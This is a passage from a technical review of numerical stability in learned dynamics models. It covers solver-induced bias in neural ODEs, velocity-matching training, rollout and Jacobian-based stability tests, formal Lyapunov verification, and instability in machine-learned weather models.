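All four models reproduce the recording exactly when each runs with the solver and step size used to train it. Explicit Euler adds energy to an oscillation, so the learned equation has to remove too much energy to compensate, while implicit Euler removes energy that the learned equation has to add back.

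For an oscillation with damping c and angular frequency ω, Lu and Tsai show that training with implicit Euler at step size h leads to an equation whose solutions grow when, to a first approximation, h(ω² − c²/4) exceeds c. For this pendulum, that happens with steps longer than about 0.05 seconds. They warn that a smaller step does not always solve the problem. It does for a damped system, but the step may have to be tiny. Their test pendulum, with damping of only 0.02 per second, would need about 1,000 steps per swing.

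They trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on ten seconds of that pendulum's motion, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The model trained with implicit Euler produced much larger swings than the true ones, and the model trained with explicit Euler produced much stronger damping. The implicit midpoint rule gave the most accurate model. Lu and Tsai also present a pendulum model trained through RK4 whose swings grow, and attribute the growth to the parts of RK4's stability region that lie in the right half of the complex plane. If that example used the same pendulum and step, this explanation is hard to accept. RK4 would shift the growth rate by less than 0.0001 per second, while the true motion decays at a rate of 0.01 per second. The step would have to be nearly 0.3 seconds for the shift to exceed the decay, so an imperfect fit seems a more likely cause.

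The effect is equally clear when only physical coefficients are unknown. In a test on a travelling wave that slowly spreads out, the true diffusion coefficient was 0.01. With a time step of 0.01, fitting through implicit Euler gave −0.01, and negative diffusion makes waves grow instead of fade. Explicit Euler gave 0.03, and the implicit midpoint rule gave 0.01.

The midpoint rule does not make up for missing training data, however. Lu and Tsai trained networks on a predator-prey system, in which every starting state has its own closed orbit. With the midpoint rule, the model stayed on the orbit it was trained on, but that orbit became an attractor, and trajectories from other starting states spiralled towards it.

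Solvers that use several past states also risk introducing extra solutions that grow, much as delay models do. The leap-frog method computes each new state from the previous two, and its solutions combine two parts, each multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. The product of the two factors is −1, so if one part decays, the other must grow. In a test with 50 noisy observations of a decaying system, the growing part made up only eight millionths of the fit, but it grew by roughly 15 per cent per step, enough to dominate the rollout within 100 steps.

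### Initial weights matched to the solver

In *Stability-Informed Initialization of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Westny, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) fitted 400 neural ODEs to linear systems with three state variables, using explicit solvers of first, second and third order. They chose systems whose eigenvalues, multiplied by the step size, lay outside the training solver's stability region. The eigenvalues of the learned Jacobians, measured at the zero state and multiplied by the step size, still lay inside the region.

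Many of the learned eigenvalues also stayed close to zero. They started there because of the default random weights in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and training rarely made their real parts much more negative. With these weights, as with the Glorot weights that Floryan analysed, some eigenvalues start with positive real parts.

Westny and colleagues therefore choose the eigenvalues first, then construct initial weights that produce them. Their program draws a random number z with a real part between −3 and −0.1 and, for complex eigenvalues, an imaginary part between −3 and 3. It keeps z only if it lies inside the solver's stability region, then divides it by the step size h to get an eigenvalue. Near the zero state, a network with small biases and activation functions of slope 1 behaves like the product of its weight matrices. In a network with n layers, the program gives each matrix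 the nth root of every chosen eigenvalue, so the product has the chosen eigenvalues. It also inserts random orthogonal matrices between the layers, which fill the weight matrices with nonzero entries but cancel in the product. Floryan's stable initial weights serve a similar purpose for one-step maps, which have no separate solver.

In one set of tests, Westny and colleagues used networks that compress a short image sequence into a state, predict how that state changes, and turn the predicted states back into images. They trained ten models per method on 60-frame predictions and tested them on longer ones.

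| Scene | Error, default weights | Error, matched weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 0.102 | 0.066 |
| Double pendulum | 0.084 | 0.061 |
| Sixteen interacting particles | 0.151 | 0.106 |
| Three-dimensional room | 0.588 | 0.176 |

The advantage grew with the length of the prediction. On sensor data from a car engine, matched weights cut the mean squared error from 0.04 to 0.01. Westny and colleagues report average errors, not how many models diverged, so the link to stability is plausible but indirect. The chosen eigenvalues also describe the network at only one state. The method applies to feedforward networks whose layers are all at least as wide as the state.

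### Long rollouts do not remove the solver's influence

In *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, Farenga and Manzoni (2026) argue that a longer training horizon does not remedy a bias introduced by the solver. For a decaying linear system, they show that as the number of steps N grows, the mean squared rollout error tends to zero for every learned rate R with |R| < 1, including incorrect ones, and to infinity for every rate with |R| > 1. When |R| < 1, the true and predicted states both decay to zero, so only the early steps contribute to the error, and dividing by N makes their contribution vanish.

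Mean squared error over a very long horizon penalises growth heavily but hardly distinguishes one decay rate from another. If the true per-step multiplier is 0.9 and the model's is 0.8, the error is 0.055 over ten steps but only 0.0009 over 1,000. In Farenga and Manzoni's illustration, the true rate is −20 + 2i and the solver is explicit Euler with a step of 0.2. For real rates, this solver is stable only between −10 and 0, and the best-fitting rate is about −4.9.

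The flattening may matter less in practice than the limit suggests, because it comes from dividing the total error by N, which does not move the minimum. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor like 1/N. The bias in the location of the minimum is more serious, and changing the horizon does not remove it.

They prove a related result for nonlinear systems under explicit Euler. If the true system has a stable equilibrium, and the total squared rollout error stays finite over an infinite horizon for every starting point in a small ball around it, then the model has an equilibrium at the same point. Every eigenvalue λ̂ of the model's Jacobian there also satisfies |1 + λ̂h| ≤ 1, which is explicit Euler's stability region. They conclude that the stability gained from long rollouts is a numerical effect and doesn't indicate that the model is faithful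 to the true system.

That conclusion is right about fidelity, but the effect is still useful for stability. Explicit Euler's stability region lies in the left half of the complex plane, so a model that meets the condition also has no growing mode at the equilibrium under an accurate solver. The premise is harder to meet because the ball contains displacements in every direction and stable recordings do not. A low training loss therefore does not show that the condition holds. The proof also assumes that h times the model's Lipschitz constant is below 1, which excludes the example with the rate −19.

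### Velocity matching

Farenga and Manzoni propose to train without a solver. Their method, velocity matching, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random pair of successive recorded states, xₖ and xₖ₊₁.
2. Compute the average velocity between them, v = (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/h.
3. Draw a random time τ between 0 and h, and find the point xₖ + τv on the straight line between the two states.
4. Evaluate the network f̂ at that point and adjust the weights to reduce ‖v − f̂(xₖ + τv)‖², averaged over a batch of such samples.

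Teacher forcing with explicit Euler compares the same v with the network's output at xₖ. This comparison is biased because v is an average over the whole step and xₖ is only the start of the step. Making the comparison along the whole line reduces the resulting error in the loss from order h to order h². For a linear system, the network's average output along the line enters the loss as it would under the implicit midpoint rule, but with no equation to solve at each step.

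A short calculation shows what this means for stability. Take a linear oscillation whose amplitude changes by a factor r per step while it turns through an angle θ, and suppose that the data cover all phases evenly. Minimising the velocity-matching loss gives a growth rate of

3(r² − 1) / (2h(1 + r² + r cos θ))

The denominator is always positive, so the learned oscillation decays if and only if the true one does. For the pendulum filmed every 0.1 seconds, the formula gives −0.254, close to the true value of −0.250.

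Farenga and Manzoni compared velocity matching with teacher forcing and with four kinds of rollout training, with horizons of 5 to 50 steps. Teacher forcing and the rollout methods all used explicit Euler. For each system, every method used the same data, network and number of updates, and ran with three sets of initial weights. The test trajectories were twice as long as the training ones. The table gives relative errors, with the best of the four rollout methods in the third column.

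| System | Teacher forcing | Best rollout training | Velocity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating rigid body | 0.151 | 0.134 | 0.026 |
| Stuart–Landau oscillator | 0.801 | 0.430 | 0.019 |
| Self-propelled particle | 0.436 | 0.409 | 0.026 |
| Burgers equation | 0.027 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Fisher–KPP equation | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| Korteweg–de Vries equation | 0.191 | 0.366 | 0.066 |

Velocity matching also took about as little training time as teacher forcing. On the first three systems, its Jacobian errors were roughly three to nine times lower. But the test favoured velocity matching, because Farenga and Manzoni ran every model with RK4 or the implicit midpoint rule and with shorter steps than in training, so the other models used a solver they had not been trained with. They did not include models trained on rollouts through RK4, which the pendulum calculation suggests would have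 had far less bias.

The other models' failures fit the theory well. The rigid body should conserve energy, but models trained through explicit Euler lost about 15 per cent of it. On the chaotic Lorenz system with a step of 0.02, the teacher-forced model came to rest at an equilibrium that should repel nearby states. The true eigenvalues at this equilibrium are about 0.09 ± 10.2i. Matching them through explicit Euler gives the learned model a real part of about −0.94, which turns the equilibrium into an attractor. This false settling is the opposite of the growth that implicit Euler causes. Velocity matching reproduced the chaotic motion and recovered the real part accurately at most of the tested step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1.

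Its advantage disappears when the model will run with explicit Euler at the training step. With a step of 0.1, explicit Euler makes solutions of even the correct pendulum equation grow by 2.4 per cent per step, whereas a model trained through explicit Euler would decay as it should. The advantage also disappears when the true decay is very fast, because the model learns too slow a rate. By the formula above, a true rate of −20 sampled every 0.2 units of time would be learned as about −7.4. Farenga and Manzoni make a similar point about the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, whose shortest waves may die out within one sampling step.

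The method also doesn't help with unlearnable directions, because every training point lies on a line between two recorded states. The paper leaves noisy data for later work, but noise is likely to be a problem, as in the earlier example of velocities computed from neighbouring angle readings.

### Changing the step size as a test

In *Learning continuous models for continuous physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2023) studied whether a trained neural ODE represents a continuous system or only a rule for one step size. According to Farenga and Manzoni, Krishnapriyan's group found that this depends on the solver used in training, and that higher-order Runge–Kutta methods give better results.

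Running a trained model with a range of solvers and step sizes can show whether it has learned the true rate of change. If it has, its error should fall as the step shrinks, then level off at the network's own error, whichever solver is used. Farenga and Manzoni ran this test on the first three systems in the table, with steps from 0.0001 to well above the training step of 0.05. As expected, the errors of the velocity-matching models followed those of the true equations at large steps and levelled off at small ones. The models trained through explicit Euler were most accurate with explicit Euler at the training step. Shorter steps made them less accurate, and higher-order solvers did not help.

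A weaker version of the test needs no true trajectory, because a model's rollouts should converge to one another as the step gets shorter. In the implicit Euler example with the rate +30, halving the step to 0.05 changes the multiplier from −0.5 to −2, which makes the instability obvious. In the explicit Euler example with the rate −19, halving the step gives a stable multiplier of 0.05, and only a longer step shows the problem. It is therefore worth trying both shorter and longer steps.

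Convergence does not show that the learned equation is stable. Solutions of the equation learned from the pendulum data with implicit Euler grow at 0.243 per second, and every solver in the first table will reproduce that growth once its steps are short enough.

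## Tests that reveal instability before a model is used

The simplest test of stability is to run the model from many starting states, for as long as its users will run it, and count the rollouts that fail. Changing the step size shows whether a neural ODE depends on its solver, but not whether it is stable.

### Long rollouts from many starts

A single average can hide failures, since the median error stays finite even if 14 of 30 rollouts blow up. Biswas (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models*, ran a neural ODE of a frictionless double pendulum for ten seconds from each of about 400 starting states. The median squared error was 0.82, but the mean was 2.1 and the 90th percentile was 6.1. Because the pendulum is chaotic, many of the large errors may come only from predictions that drifted away from the true trajectory without blowing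 up, so a count of blow-ups should accompany the quantiles. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) reports a similar split for a model of gas flow. Most of the 32 rollouts stayed as accurate as single predictions, but a few had larger errors because a shock wave coincided with the boundary between two predictions.

The number of steps before a model fails depends on how failure is defined. Dai and colleagues ended a turbulence rollout when its energy left a set band or when the flow froze. When they defined "frozen" as changing by less than 1 per cent per step, one of their networks left the band before it froze. With a limit of 5 per cent, the same network failed at step 479, about two-fifths sooner. The width of the band also affected the comparison between their main model and unrolled training. The main model lasted 2.9 times as many steps with one width and 8.5 times as many with another.

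Retraining a network with a different random seed can change how long a simulation runs before failing. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, simulated a collapsing star and used a network to calculate how neutrinos interact with matter. Their original network ran for 2,625 steps before the simulation's checks stopped it. Five new networks, trained with the same data and recipe but different random seeds, lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps. They also ran one set of weights through two pieces of code whose outputs agreed to about 15 decimal places. One run passed 2,000 steps, while the other stopped at step 293 every time they repeated it. A measured survival time therefore applies to a particular trained network and the software that runs it. Some of this sensitivity may come from the surrounding solver, since the network supplied only part of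 each step.

One-step error could not replace these runs as a test of stability. Across 14 networks, its correlation with survival time was only −0.04 after Thümmler and Kuroda accounted for whether each network's training data covered a narrow or broad range of conditions. Two versions of one network had one-step errors within 3 per cent of each other but lasted 56 and 397 steps. Runs that survived could also be inaccurate. In another run, the exact solver replaced the network for almost every calculation that appeared unlike its training data. The simulation completed 6,000 steps, but its central density ended 19.9 per cent too low.

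No finite number of rollouts can certify stability, because the rollouts may end before an instability shows or may not include the starting states that cause it. An error of one millionth that grows by 0.1 per cent per step is still only 0.02 after 10,000 steps, but it passes 1 near step 13,800. If 1 per cent of starting states lead to blow-up, 30 random starts will miss all of them 74 per cent of the time. Even 300 successful rollouts in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent for starting states drawn in the same way.

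### The spectral radius as an early warning

The Jacobian can reveal growth before it becomes visible in a rollout. Ainslie and colleagues tested this on 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with 1,024 grid points. Two of the models predict the next state directly. The other 27 predict a rate of change, which a numerical solver then turns into the next state. For these, the one-step Jacobian has the form

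J = I + Δt A

where I is the identity matrix and A describes how the learned rate responds to the state. Most of the models use a time step Δt of 0.001, so all eigenvalues of J lie close to 1 unless A is very large. A model that predicts the next state directly has no such restriction.

The table compares five of the models. An MLP is an ordinary fully connected network, and an FNO (Fourier neural operator) processes a field as a sum of waves. The growth rate is ln|λ|/Δt, where λ is the largest eigenvalue.

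| Model | Time step | Largest eigenvalue | Growth rate per unit of time | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, direct | 0.001 | 1.0493 | 48.1 | 0.59 |
| FNO, direct | 0.001 | 1.0620 | 60.2 | 0.034 |
| MLP with explicit Euler | 0.001 | 1.00018 | 0.18 | 0.0013 |
| FNO with explicit Euler | 0.001 | 1.00020 | 0.20 | 0.00011 |
| FNO with implicit Euler | 0.1 | 1.0189 | 0.19 | 0.038 |

The last model shows why the growth rate is a better measure than the eigenvalue. Its eigenvalue is not far below those of the direct models, but each of its steps covers 100 times as much time, so its growth rate is much lower, and it stayed stable through a long rollout. The linear part of the true equation gives a maximum growth rate of about 0.25. The 27 models that use a solver all have rates of 0.34 or less, while the direct models have rates about 200 times the true value. The direct models'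 errors levelled off after a few tens or hundreds of steps, which is less than one unit of time. Chaos alone would take about ten units to multiply an error by e, so it cannot explain this failure.

An eigenvalue near 1 is weak evidence that a model is good, because a model that always predicts no change has eigenvalues of exactly 1. Ainslie and colleagues make a similar point, and rely instead on how closely their models' growth rates match that of the true equation. But the largest eigenvalue also does not show whether a model lacks damping. The true equation removes the shortest waves on this grid almost completely within one step, so the corresponding eigenvalues should be close to zero. In the models with explicit solvers, they are all close to 1. These models have learned roughly the right maximum growth but hardly any of the strong damping.

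The eigenvalues also account for less of the early error than the table suggests. Ainslie and colleagues predict the rollout error after k steps as the one-step error times (a^k − 1)/(a − 1), the earlier error recursion with the spectral radius a in place of the Lipschitz constant. After ten steps, this factor is 12.5 for the direct MLP and 10.0 for the MLP with explicit Euler, but the direct model's actual error is about 460 times the Euler model's. Most of that difference must come from larger one-step errors, or from temporary growth that the eigenvalues do not capture. Their test of the formula used ten steps and only models with eigenvalues near 1, and they acknowledge that amplification contributed almost nothing to the error in that test.

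Eigenvalues at a single state can also be misleading because the Jacobian changes along a trajectory. Suppose that on odd steps a model doubles component 1, moves it into component 2 and sets everything else to zero. On even steps it doubles component 2, moves it back into component 1 and again sets everything else to zero. Each Jacobian has only zero eigenvalues, yet an error in component 1 quadruples every two steps. Ainslie and colleagues evaluated the Jacobian only at the start of each rollout, although they got similar values from 100 random starting states.

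One suggested way to estimate the largest eigenvalue of a large model's Jacobian is to average all the eigenvalues, which needs only the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. This is accurate only if the eigenvalues are all close to each other. With 1,024 eigenvalues, one at 1.02 and the rest at 1, the average is 1.00002, even though errors in the direction of the largest would double every 35 steps. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Jacobian is safer, because the fastest-growing direction eventually dominates the result.

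A model with a small spectral radius can still predict poorly. Biswas sampled the spectral radius at many states for five kinds of network, on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and a two-dimensional fluid flow. For an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, the median was below 1 on both systems, but the LSTM's average rollout error was more than twice that of the neural ODE. A model that damps every error has learned the wrong dynamics if the system is chaotic. The LSTM's median may also be too low, because Biswas varied only the current state and held the network's memory fixed, which leaves out errors that persist in the memory.

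### A loss that penalises amplification

Ainslie and colleagues also used the Jacobian J in a training loss. If r is the one-step error at a training state, their loss adds ‖Jr‖ to the usual ‖r‖, which penalises amplification of that error. They measured the effect by fitting a power of time, t^α, to the rollout error over the first 100 steps. For FNO models, α fell from 0.956 to 0.916 with explicit Euler, from 0.998 to 0.965 with RK4, and from 0.946 to 0.927 with a predictor–corrector solver.

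These changes are modest. Reducing α by 0.04 makes the error about 1.2 times smaller after 100 steps. The loss had a larger effect on the size of the error, making it roughly four to nine times smaller after ten steps, but it hardly changed the largest eigenvalues. Ainslie and colleagues attribute the lower exponents to weaker amplification in the directions that the errors take. That explanation is hard to assess because J is almost the identity in these models, so ‖Jr‖ is almost equal to ‖r‖.

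The derivation holds only for small time steps and short rollouts, and the tests covered only one equation. A spectral radius near 1 doesn't ensure long-term stability. Several MLP models with nearly ideal eigenvalues still drifted away over 100,000 steps because their one-step errors were too large.

### Separating the model's amplification from chaos

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, object that the largest eigenvalue cannot distinguish a faulty model from a faithful one, because even an accurate model of a chaotic system should have eigenvalues above 1. Ainslie and colleagues partly agree, writing in their supplement that a model of this equation with all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle would damp too much. Their comparison with the true growth rate partly answers the objection, but it uses only the linear part of the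 equation and ignores which errors the model makes.

The amplification ratio takes both into account. As before, let f be the true one-step map, g the learned one and xₙ the true state after n steps. The model's one-step error is dₙ = g(xₙ) − f(xₙ), and its rollout error eₙ, now a vector, follows

eₙ₊₁ ≈ J_g eₙ + dₙ

as long as it is small. Here J_g is the model's Jacobian at xₙ. Now imagine a model that makes exactly the same one-step errors but passes them on through the true Jacobian J_f. Its error cₙ follows

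cₙ₊₁ = J_f cₙ + dₙ, with c₀ = 0

The amplification ratio is ‖eₙ‖/‖cₙ‖. A ratio near 1 means the true dynamics would have enlarged the same mistakes as much as the model did. A much larger ratio means the model adds instability.

Suppose the true system multiplies an error by 1.02 per step. One model multiplies it by 1.06 and adds a new error of 0.001 at every step, while a second has the correct multiplier but adds 0.0034 at every step. After 50 steps, both have a rollout error of about 0.29. Dividing this by the error that the same one-step errors would produce at the true growth rate gives a ratio of 3.4 for the first model and 1 for the second. The first model therefore needs a better Jacobian, while the second needs more accurate one-step predictions.

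Subtracting the two recursions shows where a Jacobian error does damage:

eₙ₊₁ − cₙ₊₁ ≈ J_f (eₙ − cₙ) + (J_g − J_f) eₙ

The difference between the Jacobians matters only through its effect on the current error eₙ. Bangera and Gupta therefore fine-tune a trained model by running it for up to 19 steps, finding the direction of its error at each state, and penalising ‖(J_g − J_f)v‖², where v is a unit vector in that direction. They add this penalty to the ordinary one-step loss. A penalty along random directions would act mostly on directions other than the error's, because a state with 256 components has 255 other independent directions.

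### When Jacobian fine-tuning helps

Bangera and Gupta tested the method on four chaotic equations in one space dimension, including Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. They combined these with five network designs and two model sizes into 21 configurations, and trained most of them with three or five seeds. The smaller models had 8,000 to 10,000 weights and the larger ones about 33,000. They measured all errors after one Lyapunov time, which ranged from 11 to 123 steps, and counted a reduction of more than 10 per cent as an improvement.

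| Amplification ratio before fine-tuning | Smaller models improved | Typical change in error | Larger models improved | Typical change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1.25 | 0 of 17 | × 1.73 | 1 of 17 | × 1.43 |
| Between 1.25 and 4 | 9 of 14 | × 0.82 | 6 of 6 | × 0.56 |
| At least 4 | 11 of 11 | × 0.13 | 9 of 9 | × 0.018 |

Fine-tuning helped 1 of the 34 seeds with a low ratio and all 20 with a high ratio. Further training on the one-step loss alone improved none of the smaller models by more than 10 per cent, so extra training time does not explain the gains.

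The cost in one-step accuracy explains why fine-tuning made low-ratio models worse. If it multiplies the one-step errors by α and changes the amplification ratio from ρ to ρ′, the rollout error changes by a factor of

αρ′/ρ

Fine-tuning brought the median ratio to 0.99 for the smaller models and 0.93 for the larger ones, so rollout error changes by a factor of about α/ρ. A model that starts at ρ = 1 has no excess amplification to remove, so any increase in its one-step error raises its rollout error. Among the smaller models with ratios above 1.25, one-step error grew by a median factor of 2.2. In the larger ones it fell to 0.68 of its previous value, probably because their original training had not reached a minimum of the one-step loss. Measured changes in rollout error closely matched the formula, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. But α is known only after fine-tuning,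 so the ratio alone is not enough to predict the exact gain.

Using the error's own direction worked better than using random directions in 28 of 35 comparisons. The advantage over simple noise injection is less certain. Fine-tuning had the lower error on 16 of 25 seeds among the smaller models, which could easily be chance. On the one larger configuration that Bangera and Gupta compared, noise injection had the lower error on all five seeds, by 12 per cent on average, although they had tried three noise levels and only one setting of their own method. Noise is also much easier to apply, because both the penalty and the ratio require products with the true solver's Jacobian. A differentiable solver can supply these products, as can the linearised versions of some weather models, but they can't be computed from recordings alone.

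They chose the thresholds of 1.25 and 4 after seeing the results, though nearby thresholds gave a similar separation. The models are also very small, and one Lyapunov time is short for a test of long-term stability. Suppose a model's errors grow by 10 per cent per step in a direction that the data barely cover, and each step adds an error of one billionth in that direction. After 57 steps, which is one Lyapunov time for their Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data, the total error is about two millionths and hardly affects the ratio. By step 194, the error exceeds 1. Long rollouts are therefore still needed even when the ratio is low.

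A ratio below 1 isn't always a good sign either. One of the larger models had a ratio of 0.48, which means it damped its own errors more than the true system would. That lowers the error over a short rollout, but a model that damps too much may also lose motion that should persist.

### Systems that settle at an equilibrium

The tests are easier to interpret when the true system comes to rest. At a stable equilibrium, every eigenvalue of the true one-step map lies inside the unit circle, so a model eigenvalue outside it is always a mistake. The amplification ratio is also clearer: after 500 steps, it is about 2,200 for the pendulum model with the multiplier 1.01 and about 0.1 for the one with 0.97.

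A nonlinear model may have equilibria that the real system lacks, so tests should look for equilibria beyond the known one. Running Newton's method from many initial guesses can find them, including unstable equilibria that rollouts alone would miss because trajectories move away from them. The eigenvalues of the model's Jacobian at each equilibrium then show whether nearby states move toward it or away from it, and a comparison with the real system shows which equilibria are false.

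The earlier example x → 1.01x − x³ shows why the search needs to cover more than equilibria. A search for equilibria would find the unstable one at zero, where the slope is 1.01, and the two false ones at 0.1 and −0.1, where the slope is 0.98. It would miss the cycle in which the model alternates between √2.01 (about 1.418) and −√2.01. Predictions that start outside this range blow up, because each step increases the size of x.

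The remaining step is to estimate which starting states lead to which equilibrium. With two or three state components, one can run the model from a grid of starting states and map the results. In the example, starts between −1.418 and 1.418 end at one of the false equilibria, apart from rare ones that land exactly on zero. A test set limited to starts between −1 and 1 would therefore show runs settling at false equilibria but none blowing up. In higher dimensions a full grid requires too many runs, since ten values for each of ten components give ten billion starts. Random starts provide only an estimate, and the search for equilibria may also miss some.

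### Checking every state in a region

The penalties on Lyapunov functions described earlier act only at sampled states. Formal verification instead proves that such a function is positive and decreasing at every state in a region except the equilibrium.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes the proof manageable by using a network with ReLU units for V. Each unit outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise, so the network divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and is linear on each. V is therefore lowest at a corner of each piece, and checking that it is positive at the corners proves that it is positive throughout the piece. The rate of change of V is ∇V·f, where f is now the system's rate of change. Since ∇V is constant within a piece, the program only has to bound f. If the bound is too loose to be conclusive, the program divides the piece and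 tries again.

When a condition fails, the program returns a counterexample, and training continues with that state added to the data. In one two-dimensional example, an early network divided the region into 16 pieces and failed on ten of them. For the same equations, training and checking together produced a valid function with 73 pieces in about eight seconds.

Yarbrough and colleagues certified systems with two to ten state components, with a one-hour limit per run. An epidemic model with ten components took 77 seconds, but a robot arm with only four components and a neural controller took 53 minutes. A network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units had 6.4 million pieces, and listing them took almost 16 minutes before any stability check. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such a V is positive is co-NP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient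 general method. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky models above have 1,024 state components, about a hundred times as many as the largest system they certified.

Most certificates leave a small gap around the equilibrium because V and its rate of decrease both approach zero there, so even a slightly loose bound is inconclusive. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states whose components are all within one millionth of zero, while the competing methods exclude states within a distance of about 0.0001 to 0.1, depending on the method. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a method without this gap. Checking the eigenvalues at the equilibrium can also close the gap if the local basin they imply covers the excluded states.

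Even if the Lyapunov function V decreases everywhere in a box, a trajectory may leave the box and reach states that the proof does not cover. The safe starting states are those with V below some value c, where c is low enough that every state with V below c lies inside the box.

### From the model to the real system

Yarbrough and colleagues check known equations, some with a neural network as controller, rather than a learned dynamics model. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a case closer to the present problem, in which a small ReLU network stands in for the dynamics of a drone. A proof there applies to the network, and whether the drone is also stable depends on how closely the network matches it.

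Suppose the model is dx/dt = −x and the real system is dx/dt = −x + 0.1. Using the Lyapunov function V = x², a verifier can prove that the model converges to zero from every state. The real system instead comes to rest at 0.1. The proof is correct for the model, but within 0.1 of zero, the velocity error of 0.1 is larger than the model's speed, so V may not decrease in the real system.

The certificate carries over wherever the model's velocity error stays below the limit that Kashima and colleagues derived for their stable models. Checking this requires an error bound over the whole region, which recordings of a settling system do not provide.

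*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) avoids the need for a separate error bound by restricting the form of the model. It trains a controller for an iron ball held up by a magnet, and a solver called dReal proves that the Lyapunov conditions hold over a set of states. The proof uses equations reconstructed by formula from recorded data and a fixed list of functions. It applies to the real ball if the reconstruction is exact, which requires the list to include every term in the true equations. A general neural network has no such list, so a proof about it still needs an independent bound on its error.

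## Evidence from weather, climate and robot models

Formal proofs of stability cover systems with up to about ten state components, while a weather model on a quarter-degree grid has more than a million grid points and several variables at each. Weather, climate and robot models therefore show whether the failures of small systems also occur at full scale, and many of them learn from real recordings. But the causes of failure are harder to isolate in these models, partly because nobody has the exact equations of the atmosphere or of a walking robot. Dai and colleagues could compute how a model's errors would grow or shrink under the true equations of turbulence, but researchers cannot do the same here. Models from different groups also differ in data, architecture, resolution and time step all at once.

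The atmosphere is also chaotic, and sunlight and the oceans keep driving it, so its recorded values stay within bounds but never settle at an equilibrium. A large error after a month is therefore normal, but blow-up is still a model failure. Drift is harder to judge because the climate changes. In *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out that greenhouse gases alter the climate's statistics and that there are no observations of the future to test projections against. Most of the models below learn from ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model, so their training data is partly simulated.

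### Spectral bias and the 2023 argument

Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns and miss fine-scale variation, a tendency called spectral bias. *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh, 2023) argues that this bias is the universal cause of instability in learned models of turbulent flow.

Their derivation uses a network with one hidden layer. The wavenumber k counts how many waves fit into a given distance, so a large k means fine detail. The gradient that corrects an error at wavenumber k is roughly proportional to

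A(k) e^(−π|k|/(2|w|))

where A(k) is the size of the remaining error at that wavenumber and w is one of the network's weights. Both factors are small for fine detail. The exponential falls as k rises, and A(k) is small because fine waves carry little energy. In the simplified two-layer atmosphere that they used for testing, the broadest waves have about a million times the power of the finest. Training therefore nearly stops before the network has learned the fine waves.

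However, the input in this derivation is a single number, and k describes how quickly the output varies with that number. On a weather map, k describes how quickly a field varies from place to place, so the derivation supports the claim only by analogy. Floryan's linear analysis gives a more direct reason. The linear model learns each direction at a speed proportional to the data's variance in that direction, so the finest waves would be almost unlearnable, taking a million times as long to learn as the broadest. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that longer training cannot remove the bias, but in the linear model it eventually would.

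The error starts small, in the fine waves at the first step. Turbulence couples waves of different sizes, so the error spreads to the broad ones. The forecast stays bounded but turns unrealistically smooth if the broad waves become too weak, and blows up if they become too strong. In the two-layer atmosphere, errors in the lower layer made the flow carry too much heat between latitudes, which increased the transport of momentum and finally produced impossible winds.

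Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the weather models FourCastNet, GraphCast and a version of Pangu-Weather with a one-hour step blew up in long rollouts. Pangu-Weather with longer steps stayed bounded, but its ten-year average had strong high-altitude winds over the equator, where the average should be near zero. They acknowledge that GraphCast's spectral bias appeared constant over time, so something else might have caused its instability.

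### The FouRKS remedy

The proposed remedy, FouRKS, has three parts. A penalty during training makes the strength of the predicted fine waves match the data. An RK4 solver inside the network reduces the growth of errors. During the rollout, the program retrains the network's last two layers every two simulated days so that the fine-scale spectrum returns to its average in the training data. The table gives the results for the two-layer atmosphere.

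| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Unphysical after 100 days |
| With RK4 only | Slower error growth for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
| With the spectral penalty only | Correct spectrum after one step, but faster error growth than the ordinary network |
| With both | Steady error for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
| With all three parts | Stable for 300,000 days, or about 820 years |

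On ERA5 data, the full method ran for ten simulated years on a coarse 2° grid with three variables. These results were striking for the time, but they don't establish the proposed cause. The penalty alone removed most of the spectral bias from a single step but made the rollout worse, possibly because it constrains the strength of the waves but not their position. The long runs also depended on a correction that repeatedly forces the spectrum towards the known answer, so the close match between the final spectrum and ERA5 is weak evidence that the model learned the fine scales.

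Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried adding noise to the training targets, which did not help. This agrees with the earlier linear example, in which noise stabilised a model only when it was added to the inputs. Ainslie and colleagues have since applied a spectral penalty to the predicted rate of change instead of the predicted state.

### Fine-scale energy in eight weather models

Lehmann and colleagues tested the chain more broadly by running eight weather models for two years and recording when the energy in waves shorter than 400 kilometres exceeded a limit based on ERA5. The table compares this date with the date when one variable, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, began to blow up.

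| Model | Excess fine-scale energy | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | none |
| SFNO | day 142 | none |
| DLESyM | day 14 | none |
| AIFS | day 15 | day 21 |
| GraphCast | day 10 | day 326 |
| FuXi | day 5 | day 158 |
| FourCastNet | day 0 | day 12 |

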